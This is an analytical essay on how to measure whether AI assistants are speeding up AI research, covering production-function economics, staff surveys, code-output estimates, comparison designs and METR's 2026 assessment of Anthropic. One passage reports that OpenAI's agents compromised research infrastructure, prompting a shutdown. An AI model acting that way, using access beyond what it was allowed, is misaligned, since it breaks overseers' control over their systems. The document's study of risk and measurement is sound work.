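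An experiment by METR suggests that spending more on AI assistants can quickly stop producing gains. Cunningham, Shetty and others had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The curve for the agents comes from a single run on one heavily optimised task, so it illustrates the risk of diminishing returns but is weak evidence of their size.

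Other analysts disagree about how far the loop is from sustaining itself. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. Eth and Davidson, in a 2025 report for Forethought, found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort needed to improve it was growing, which implies a return above 1. They concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI can do all the work of AI research.

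Whitfill and Wu's conclusion concerns full automation, so it doesn't directly contradict a calculation about today's assistants. With full automation, every gain in efficiency lets the laboratory run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. They find that if labour and research compute are complements, this leads to explosive growth with fixed compute only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises, which they consider fairly implausible. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the power of labour must be greater than d. A power of 0.55 is too low if efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, since d is then 1, but high enough if efficiency has grown 10x a year while effort tripled, since d is then 0.48.

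### Inputs that grew together

Data on past progress might seem to be the obvious source for the powers a and b. But if progress was steady, the production function implies only that:

a × growth of labour + b × growth of compute = d × growth of efficiency

This is one equation with three unknowns. If labour, research compute and efficiency all tripled each year, labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 fit the record equally well, as long as the exponent on compute makes up the difference. But an exponent of 0.3 implies that doubling total progress takes an uplift of 21x, while 0.7 implies 3.7x. To tell them apart, an analyst needs periods in which labour grew and compute did not, or the reverse, because more years of the same growth would still fit both.

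Published growth rates for research labour and compute are close to each other. Whitfill and Wu estimate that the headcounts of OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Both are imperfect measures of research inputs, since headcounts include sales staff and chips also serve customers. By Kwa's estimate, tripling compute each year would by itself raise research input by about 1.6x a year (3^0.45 ≈ 1.64). Research output would therefore have increased each year even without AI assistance, though rising difficulty would have offset part of the increase.

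According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI said the rise coincided with wider use of its Codex agent and greater availability of compute. Either could explain the rise, and the total number of experiments doesn't show how much each contributed.

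Prices also provide evidence on substitution. If chips become cheaper relative to researchers and laboratories respond by using many more chips per person, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu applied this idea to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 2.58, which implies that labour and research compute can easily replace each other.

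They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, rather than on the raw amount of compute. Each of these experiments takes more compute as models grow. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs raw compute or a number of these large experiments.

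The second result is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of possible large experiments in advance and puts nearly the same variable on both sides of the regression. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Their first result rests on better data, but it still depends on imputed salaries and on the assumption that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs.

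*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between scientists and compute, and noted that research would rely less on compute if scientists were harder to replace.

If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's power equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. A labour power of one third would raise the uplift needed for a doubling to between 16x and 27x. But that cost includes final training runs, and a laboratory that can't hire good researchers fast enough will spend less on them than they are worth.

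Researchers' own preferences give a different estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked researchers how much they would sacrifice to avoid losing the best coding agents for three months. When the sacrifice was compute, the median answer was 30% of the team's supply, and when it was staff, 40% of the team. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) puts the number of respondents at 101. If the two losses are equally bad, then in the Cobb-Douglas case:

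0.6^a = 0.7^b

With a + b = 1, this gives a labour power of about 0.41. It implies that the agents are worth a 1.7-fold increase in headcount and speed up algorithmic research by about 1.2x, far below the uplift needed for a doubling. The calculation is crude because it combines medians from two hypothetical questions, and staff may have compared frontier agents with older ones rather than with no AI.

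An experiment would be much better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and research compute, possibly using AI labour to save money, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If the two separate gains multiply to less than the gain from doubling both, the inputs are complements. With powers of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, doubling labour speeds up progress by 1.46x and doubling compute by 1.37x, which multiply to the 2x from doubling both. If σ were 0.5, the separate gains would be only 1.38x and 1.29x, which multiply to 1.78x, while doubling both would still give 2x.

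### Dividing the credit

Even if we knew the production function exactly, there would be no unique share of progress to attribute to AI. Suppose the powers are again 0.55 and 0.45, AI makes labour four times as productive, and research compute also grows fourfold. Ignoring diminishing returns, the rate of progress rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3.

- If AI comes first, it raises the rate to 4^0.55, or 2.14. It gets 1.14 of the 3 units, or 38%.
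- If compute comes first, it raises the rate to 4^0.45, or 1.87. AI then adds the remaining 2.13 units, or 71%.
- On a logarithmic scale, AI gets 0.55 × ln 4 of a total of ln 4, or 55%, in either order.

The first calculation gives what AI would have achieved without the extra compute, and the second gives what the laboratory would lose today if it gave up AI. The results differ because faster researchers make better use of additional compute, and each calculation assigns this joint gain to whichever input is added last. Taking logarithms removes the dependence on order only if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, AI's share on a logarithmic scale is 38% when it is added first and 70% when it is added last. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess for Anthropic is about 80%. A single figure like this is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for dividing joint gains.

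The extra compute may itself be a result of AI. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, each additional chip for experiments yields more, so a laboratory has reason to buy more chips. In the Cobb-Douglas example, if chip prices and the value of research output stay the same, the most profitable response to a fourfold uplift is to use four times as much research compute. AI's share of the increase in the rate would then be 100%.

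How much of the gain from added research compute to attribute to AI depends on what the laboratory would have done without AI. Chips it ordered before its AI assistants became useful would have arrived anyway, so only the gain from using them better is due to AI. If management bought the chips because agents had begun to design more good experiments than the laboratory could run, the purchase counts as part of AI's effect. Dated purchase decisions and budget documents could help distinguish these cases, but outsiders don't have them.

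AI assistance also takes compute away from experiments. If a laboratory moves 20% of its research compute to running agents, the loss of experiments lowers the rate of progress by about 10%, and the agents must provide an uplift of 1.2x to offset that loss. An analyst will therefore give AI too much credit if they compare the actual laboratory with one that has no agents but runs the same number of experiments.

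Revenue creates a longer loop, in which better models earn more and the income pays for chips, data and staff that improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model and show that it can make an acceleration self-sustaining even when AI's effect on research is too weak to do so alone. Their broadest definition of the feedback includes a chip bought with income from Claude, even if no AI system helped with any research. Laboratories' accounts don't clearly show which chips these are, because most of the spending is funded by investors, who are betting on future models as well as present sales.

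## Tracing the gains to AI use inside a laboratory

Someone has to measure uplift before a production function can convert it into a faster rate of progress. Laboratories can ask who had the ideas behind a new model, ask staff how much more they get done with AI, count what AI systems produce, or compare teams and periods with different access to AI. Staff reports and output counts provide evidence on how AI use affects research effort, while the authorship of ideas provides evidence on how that effort leads to algorithmic gains. A good comparison between teams could cover both links.

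### Who had the ideas

Anthropic credited the identifiable gains behind Claude Mythos Preview to human research, based on interviews with staff, but did not publish what those gains were. The people involved would probably have known if an AI system had proposed the decisive method, so the interviews are reasonable evidence that no single AI discovery produced the jump. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's account, however.

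Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports how OpenAI's researchers answered similar questions about two of the company's models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers attributed every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

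When an idea works only after someone else's change, the gain depends on both contributions and has no single author. Crediting gains by authorship can also overstate the effect of AI, because if Codex suggests an idea that a researcher would have had a week later, it has saved the laboratory only a week.

The larger problem is that these interviews miss time savings. Suppose people come up with all of a laboratory's ideas, and a team needs two months to turn each one into a tested improvement. Working on one idea at a time, the team finishes six a year. If AI agents halve the time, it finishes twelve. An interviewer would trace all twelve to people and attribute none to AI, even though the team would have finished only six without it.

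This matters a lot if Anthropic is right that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Saving half a day on each of several hundred fixes could speed up a project considerably. Interviews about ideas are poorly suited to measuring that gain, because nobody would name those fixes as the advance behind a new model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, in a passage that Kwa quotes, described the acceleration from AI as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

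Gains are easiest to attribute to AI when agents do a whole project. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. This shows that agents can make a research advance, but not that they improved a frontier model, because the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

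Anthropic also tested whether its models could have improved researchers' decisions. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models to propose the next step from the record up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposals with the researchers' choices. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

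### What staff report

Researchers are better placed than anyone to notice small time savings, so Anthropic has repeatedly asked them about uplift from AI. *wunan's shortform*, a forum thread, reports that in Anthropic's survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, the median answer was 2x and the mean was over 3x, which implies that a few people gave very high answers. The thread also includes doubts about the figures' accuracy, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

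Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could take over the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy, so in its February 2026 risk report it used the survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research.

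METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, found this survey evidence inadequate. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

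The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey opened by telling employees that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the table containing the crucial question asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five employees at first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it received only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people whose answers imply high risk can only shift the result toward lower risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the original risk report counted this person as a no.

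METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. For attribution, the more serious flaw is that the argument overlooked partial automation, as METR pointed out. Even knowing for certain whether the model could replace a researcher would leave the uplift unknown, because a model that cannot replace any researcher may still make all of them faster.

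In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Since then, according to Kwa, METR has surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who reported an uplift of around 2x. METR has also found it can no longer run the same kind of trial, because developers are too unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests the tools have become much more useful, but it also removes the best check on self-reports. A trial limited to developers who still agree to work without AI would probably understate the gain, since those who benefit most are the most likely to refuse.

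The poll about Mythos Preview in March 2026 was larger, with 130 respondents from Anthropic's research teams and a median reported uplift of about 4x. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. But according to the Opus 4.7 system card, the poll was informal and opt-in, and it ran on Slack with fixed answer options and 1.25x as an example. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the median, while the low example may have lowered it. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4x.

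Researchers can accurately report their own speedups and still overstate the gain to their team. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish a four-hour task in one hour, but a colleague then needs an extra hour to check the AI's code. The researcher can truthfully report a 4x speedup, but the team's total work has fallen from four hours to two, which is a 2x speedup.

Staff already had AI tools in 2025, so only the growth in uplift since then could help explain a change in the trend. Uplift doubled from 2x in late 2025 to 4x in March 2026. The rise may have been larger, because the first figure comes from heavy users and the second from a broader group. By autumn, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported an average uplift of about 12x, according to The Indian Express. However, they have no experience of doing this autumn's tasks without AI, so they have to guess at the comparison.

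People may find it easier to say which of two options they prefer. Infobae reports that in a small OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer combined with a model from 2024. This baseline at least includes older AI tools. The poll does not measure the size of the uplift, but OpenAI's larger survey about giving up staff or compute implies a far smaller one than Anthropic's polls do.

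### From lines of code to uplift

Records of work do not depend on anyone's memory. Most of the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output per person came within a few months. Output was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's note of July 2026 tries to convert this increase into an uplift for researchers. In its simplest form:

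uplift = M^β

Here M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8x. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code.

It also assumes that coding and other research work are moderately substitutable, but the estimate changes little if they are more or less so. The implied uplift is 2.75x with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the lowest that Kwa finds plausible, and 3.07x with an elasticity of 3. A lower elasticity implies a larger speed-up per hour of coding but less time spent on coding, and the two effects nearly cancel. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

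The quality of the code matters much more. In the 2025 trial, ten developers worked with and without AI, and their code was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output to about 4.4x. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up important code less than routine code, and the two adjustments together give an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. He doubts that wordiness could account for more than about a factor of two, since AI already wrote most of the code when output was only 2.5 times its old level.

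AI also leads people to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing an entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. He suggests that such code might be 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. People may also write more code because they enjoy working with agents.

Kwa kept β at 0.5 throughout but acknowledged that a fuller analysis should vary it. The table varies β using the simple formula. One discount divides output by 1.83 to account for wordiness. The other is based on the purely illustrative assumption that half the new total is code worth a tenth as much as normal code.

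| Code output that counts | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x, no discount | 1.87x | 2.83x | 4.29x |
| 4.4x, either discount | 1.56x | 2.09x | 2.81x |
| 2.4x, both discounts | 1.30x | 1.55x | 1.85x |

The same records are therefore compatible with an uplift of 1.3x or of more than 4x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and he thinks the true value is probably above 2x. If AI also made the non-coding half of research 1.3 times as productive, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use. It could also count researchers separately, because the eightfold figure covers everyone who has contributed code in the past year.

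### Work that agents lead or finish

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index classifies research work by how much of it Claude does, using a rating scale from Epoch AI. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. For more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude at least did large chunks under close human direction. It did not do any of the measured work fully autonomously.

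These shares alone are not enough to calculate an uplift. Suppose they refer to the time the work used to take, and that people now spend no time on the 26%. If nothing else has become faster, the uplift is 1 / 0.74, or 1.35x. If people also need only half as long for the next 64%, it is 1 / (0.32 + 0.10), or 2.4x. Choosing between these values requires knowing how long people still spend supervising, directing and correcting Claude.

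In its November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions, but only 29% for building the environments that models use in training and evaluation. The low rate for environments is a reason for caution about expecting AI assistance to speed up post-training.

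OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could substantially change the agents' success rate. Suppose agents always complete 70% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. If 15% of delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and the easy share rises to 56%, the success rate rises to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But in its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

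Spending on agents has grown much faster than their success rate. OpenAI values each researcher's daily use at the prices it charges outside customers:

| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The median quadrupled in about two months, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The growth started earlier. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling about every five weeks. Between May and October, agents' daily work per researcher rose from half of an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays.

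These are measures of input, so an agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to them as one that succeeds. A researcher running 16 agents at once also cannot check them all closely. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the public frontier since late 2024. The two indices use different tests, so the small difference means little. OpenAI's index so far shows no sign of a gain close to the growth in agent use, but most of that growth is too recent to have affected finished models.

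Declining requests for help from colleagues may be a better indication of time saved. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main internal technical support channels, and it knew of no other human-run channel where those questions had gone instead. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. When an agent answers such a question, it saves time for both the researcher asking and the colleague who would have answered. This is good evidence of more research effort, though the laboratory still needs to turn that effort into better algorithms.

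### Comparing teams, companies and periods

To test whether more research effort leads to better algorithms, a comparison needs a measure closer to algorithmic progress than code or token counts. A laboratory could count the algorithmic improvements that pass its tests each month, weight each by its compute multiplier, and examine how the total varies with access to AI.

The easiest design compares the months before and after staff get a stronger model. Anthropic has done this for code by marking the dates of new models on its chart of output per person. Output began to climb when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster once models could work alone for longer. This timing is evidence that the models increased code output, especially since output had not grown in the previous four years. Nobody appears to have published the same chart for algorithmic improvements.

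The design assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, and that assumption can easily fail. OpenAI's records show that spending per researcher rose sharply in late July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer, guessed that staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra at that time. But on 20 July OpenAI had also shut down the service that ran its training environments, after discovering that its agents had compromised research infrastructure, and then restored the service with many restrictions. Teams had to rebuild their workflows and could have used agents to do it, so some of the increase may have come from that work. A before-and-after comparison would credit all of it to the new model.

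Comparing early with late adopters removes changes that affect everyone:

effect of AI = (early teams' output after / before) ÷ (late teams' output after / before)

If early adopters go from 4 tested improvements a quarter to 10, and late adopters go from 4 to 6, the estimated effect is 2.5 / 1.5, or 1.67x. This assumes that both groups' output would otherwise have grown at the same rate. It may not have, since the teams that adopt agents first often have the work that suits agents best or the most energetic staff. The groups also affect each other. The comparison understates the effect if the late teams use tools that the early teams built with AI, and overstates it if the early teams' agents submit so many experiments that the late teams have to wait for compute.

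A laboratory could deal with the selection problem by giving teams access to a new model in random order. The main difficulty would be the small number of teams. Suppose luck makes the output of otherwise identical teams vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale. With 20 teams in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/20), or 0.16, so an effect would have to be about 1.4x to reach two standard errors. With five teams in each group, it would have to be about 1.9x.

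No laboratory appears to have published a comparison of this kind for research progress. Johnston and colleagues compare groups of users, but they measure only usage. For example, token output rose 13-fold among OpenAI's legal staff and more than 50-fold among its researchers over the same months. Nearly everyone at OpenAI now uses Codex, so a late-adopting group may no longer exist there unless management creates one.

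Another approach is to compare companies, since one may have a strong internal model months before its rivals. If Anthropic sped up after its staff began using Mythos Preview and other laboratories did not, that would be evidence that the model helped. The comparison assumes that the companies would otherwise have followed parallel trends, but they differ in staff, chips and data and start large training runs at different times. The rivals also have capable agents of their own, so a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI would at best measure the advantage of one good assistant over another. Two laboratories with equally useful assistants would show no difference even if AI had doubled the pace of both. Published scores do not yet allow a clean test, because each company's internal index uses its own benchmarks.

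An interruption in AI use would be the most direct natural experiment. OpenAI has published figures on one interruption, but it mainly affected training rather than AI use. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI does not report what happened to the rate of algorithmic improvements.

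The episode still suggests what would happen if a laboratory suspended its best research agent. Staff would switch to the next best one, so the suspension would measure only the difference between the two. They might also postpone work that suits agents. If a team puts off half its work for two weeks and catches up in the next two, its output is 50% below normal and then 50% above, leaving the month's total unchanged. An analyst who looked only at the first two weeks would greatly overstate the effect of AI.

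The loss of output during a suspension can also overstate what AI had added, because staff have come to depend on it. One Anthropic employee said in spring 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. If such people had to work without agents, they would be out of practice and would face a large body of code that they had not written. A laboratory that had never adopted agents would have neither problem.

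None of these methods measures the rate of progress without AI. Interviewees and survey respondents have to imagine it, usage records cover only what people did with AI, and the available comparison groups use AI too. A laboratory could come closer to measuring it by randomly choosing teams to keep last year's tools for six months and tracking their tested improvements. Even those teams would work with data, software and ideas that their colleagues had produced with newer models.

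## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether any bottleneck would soon stop it. Outsiders trying to attribute an acceleration to AI usually have to work from a single poll, index or set of code counts. METR could compare all of these at Anthropic, along with compute records and interviews. It concluded that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months.

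### What METR could see

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. The scope of the interviews was wide, but the two sides set it beforehand and left out particularly sensitive topics. Zvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, which included:

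- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount that agents spent on them;
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency, data efficiency and the use of chips, both in pre-training and in reinforcement learning;
- training compute, broken down by area;
- headcount, and records that credit progress to particular employees;
- surveys of uplift by team, code counts, and spending on AI agents over time;
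- documents on research contributions that AI systems made on their own.

These records cover every link between AI use and capability, including the middle one, which outsiders know least about. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive.

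Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met METR's staff often, collected data and did some of the analysis. They probably kept METR from misreading unfamiliar records, but they also gave Anthropic some influence over how METR understood those records. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

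In return for access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and could publish its highest-level conclusions. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

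Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled the matter. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Some of METR's staff disagreed with each other after seeing it. The doubling is the view of most people who worked on the project.

### How fast Anthropic is improving

METR began with a reason to doubt a clear acceleration in total AI progress. Much of that progress comes from more training compute, and ideas get harder to find, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

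The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The newest data come from the three unreleased models, which The Indian Express lists by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They account for the rise from the 1.7x speed-up in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, but the estimate had already been rising. According to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5x or more six weeks before METR's report.

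METR's report contains several other figures for the same acceleration.

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9x, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x | The main analysis of Anthropic's models and its statistical error |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | The spread of estimates under other analysis choices |
| 1.4x | The estimate with all developers' models included |
| About 2x, possibly nearer 1.3x or 3x | METR's overall judgement of the true acceleration |

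The confidence interval evidently covers only the uncertainty within the main analysis, since some of the other analyses give estimates well below it. In any test for a break, choices such as the break date and the baseline models matter, and they can change the estimate more than chance does. A reader who sees only "1.5x to 2.8x" will therefore think the acceleration is better established than it is.

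Including other developers' models gives 1.4x rather than 1.9x, and Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would make the baseline too low and put the true acceleration closer to 1.4x. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would distort the comparison and 1.9x would be the better figure for Anthropic.

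A modest change in the baseline can produce the whole gap. If Anthropic's index now rises by 30 points a year, a factor of 1.9 implies that it previously rose by about 16 points a year, and a factor of 1.4 implies about 21.

METR's range of 1.3x to 3x is a judgement based on the index and the redacted evidence, not the output of a regression. Zvi calls it a confidence interval, but METR says more loosely that it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to either end. The range covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is even less sure about broader work.

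Anthropic's August 2026 risk report provides a second figure. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". Although 1.97x is close to 1.9x, this is weak confirmation because both figures come from Anthropic's records.

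People who can see only released models have the most reason to doubt the acceleration itself. The main evidence against a single jump with Claude Mythos is that unreleased models continue the faster trend, and outsiders cannot test those models. METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1x, would also be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

### From a faster pace to AI's share

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the firmest step in the attribution because a developer knows how many operations it used to train each model, so METR could work from records where outsiders have to estimate. It rules out the most direct alternative to AI assistance but leaves several others, including staff, research compute, data and a large discovery by people.

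These other causes probably played a large role at first. METR judged that factors other than AI had influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026. Staff reported an uplift of only about 2x in late 2025, and the models that appeared then came from even earlier research, so an acceleration already under way needed another cause, possibly a new source of data or a discovery whose effect later faded.

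Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which METR calls substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is now improving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would supply 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without the AI assistance added since the baseline, the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one, or 1.14 times if the 80% is applied on a logarithmic scale.

The 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, while the 1.9x covers the whole year before, so AI's contribution over that year can't be calculated as 80% of the 0.9 years of additional progress, or 0.72 years. For example, if AI's share rose evenly from 30% to 80% over the year while the pace held at 1.9x, its average share would be 55%, and AI would have contributed about half a year of additional progress.

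The evidence for AI's role comes largely from staff. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the uplift they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

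A rough calculation shows why METR could dismiss the 12x figure and still find the surveys consistent with a doubling. Assume, with Greenblatt, that research labour has a power of 0.55 and that algorithms supply two thirds of total progress. Only growth in uplift since the baseline counts, and growth from 2x in late 2025 to 12x is a factor of six:

increase in algorithmic progress = 6^0.55 ≈ 2.7x

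increase in total progress = (2/3 × 2.7) + 1/3 ≈ 2.1x

This is close to METR's estimate, but partly by luck. Staff used earlier assistants for the research that produced the models METR measured. If the uplift was about 6x during most of that research, as the polls about Mythos 5 suggest, it had grown only threefold, and the same calculation gives about 1.55x. Both results would be lower if they accounted for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The polls are therefore compatible with AI having caused a large part of the acceleration, but they cannot establish that it caused 80%.

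Interviewees told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still secondary. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The interviewees' description fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, and it means no list of discoveries made by AI could support the 80% figure.

The table shows how much of this reasoning an outsider can check.

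| Step | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster | Scores of released models, earlier estimates in system cards | Scores of the unreleased models, results on Anthropic's own benchmarks |
| Training compute did not cause it | Rough outside estimates of training compute | Anthropic's records of the compute it used |
| Other causes mattered more in late 2025 | Release dates, published methods | Past efficiency gains, headcount, records of who contributed what |
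| AI use could explain a doubling | Earlier polls, code counts, the R&D Automation Index | Most of the interviews, surveys by team, spending on agents |
| AI's share is now about 80% | Whether the figure fits a given economic model | How METR weighed the evidence |
| No significant bottleneck in the next 12 months | Public trends in chips and data | METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

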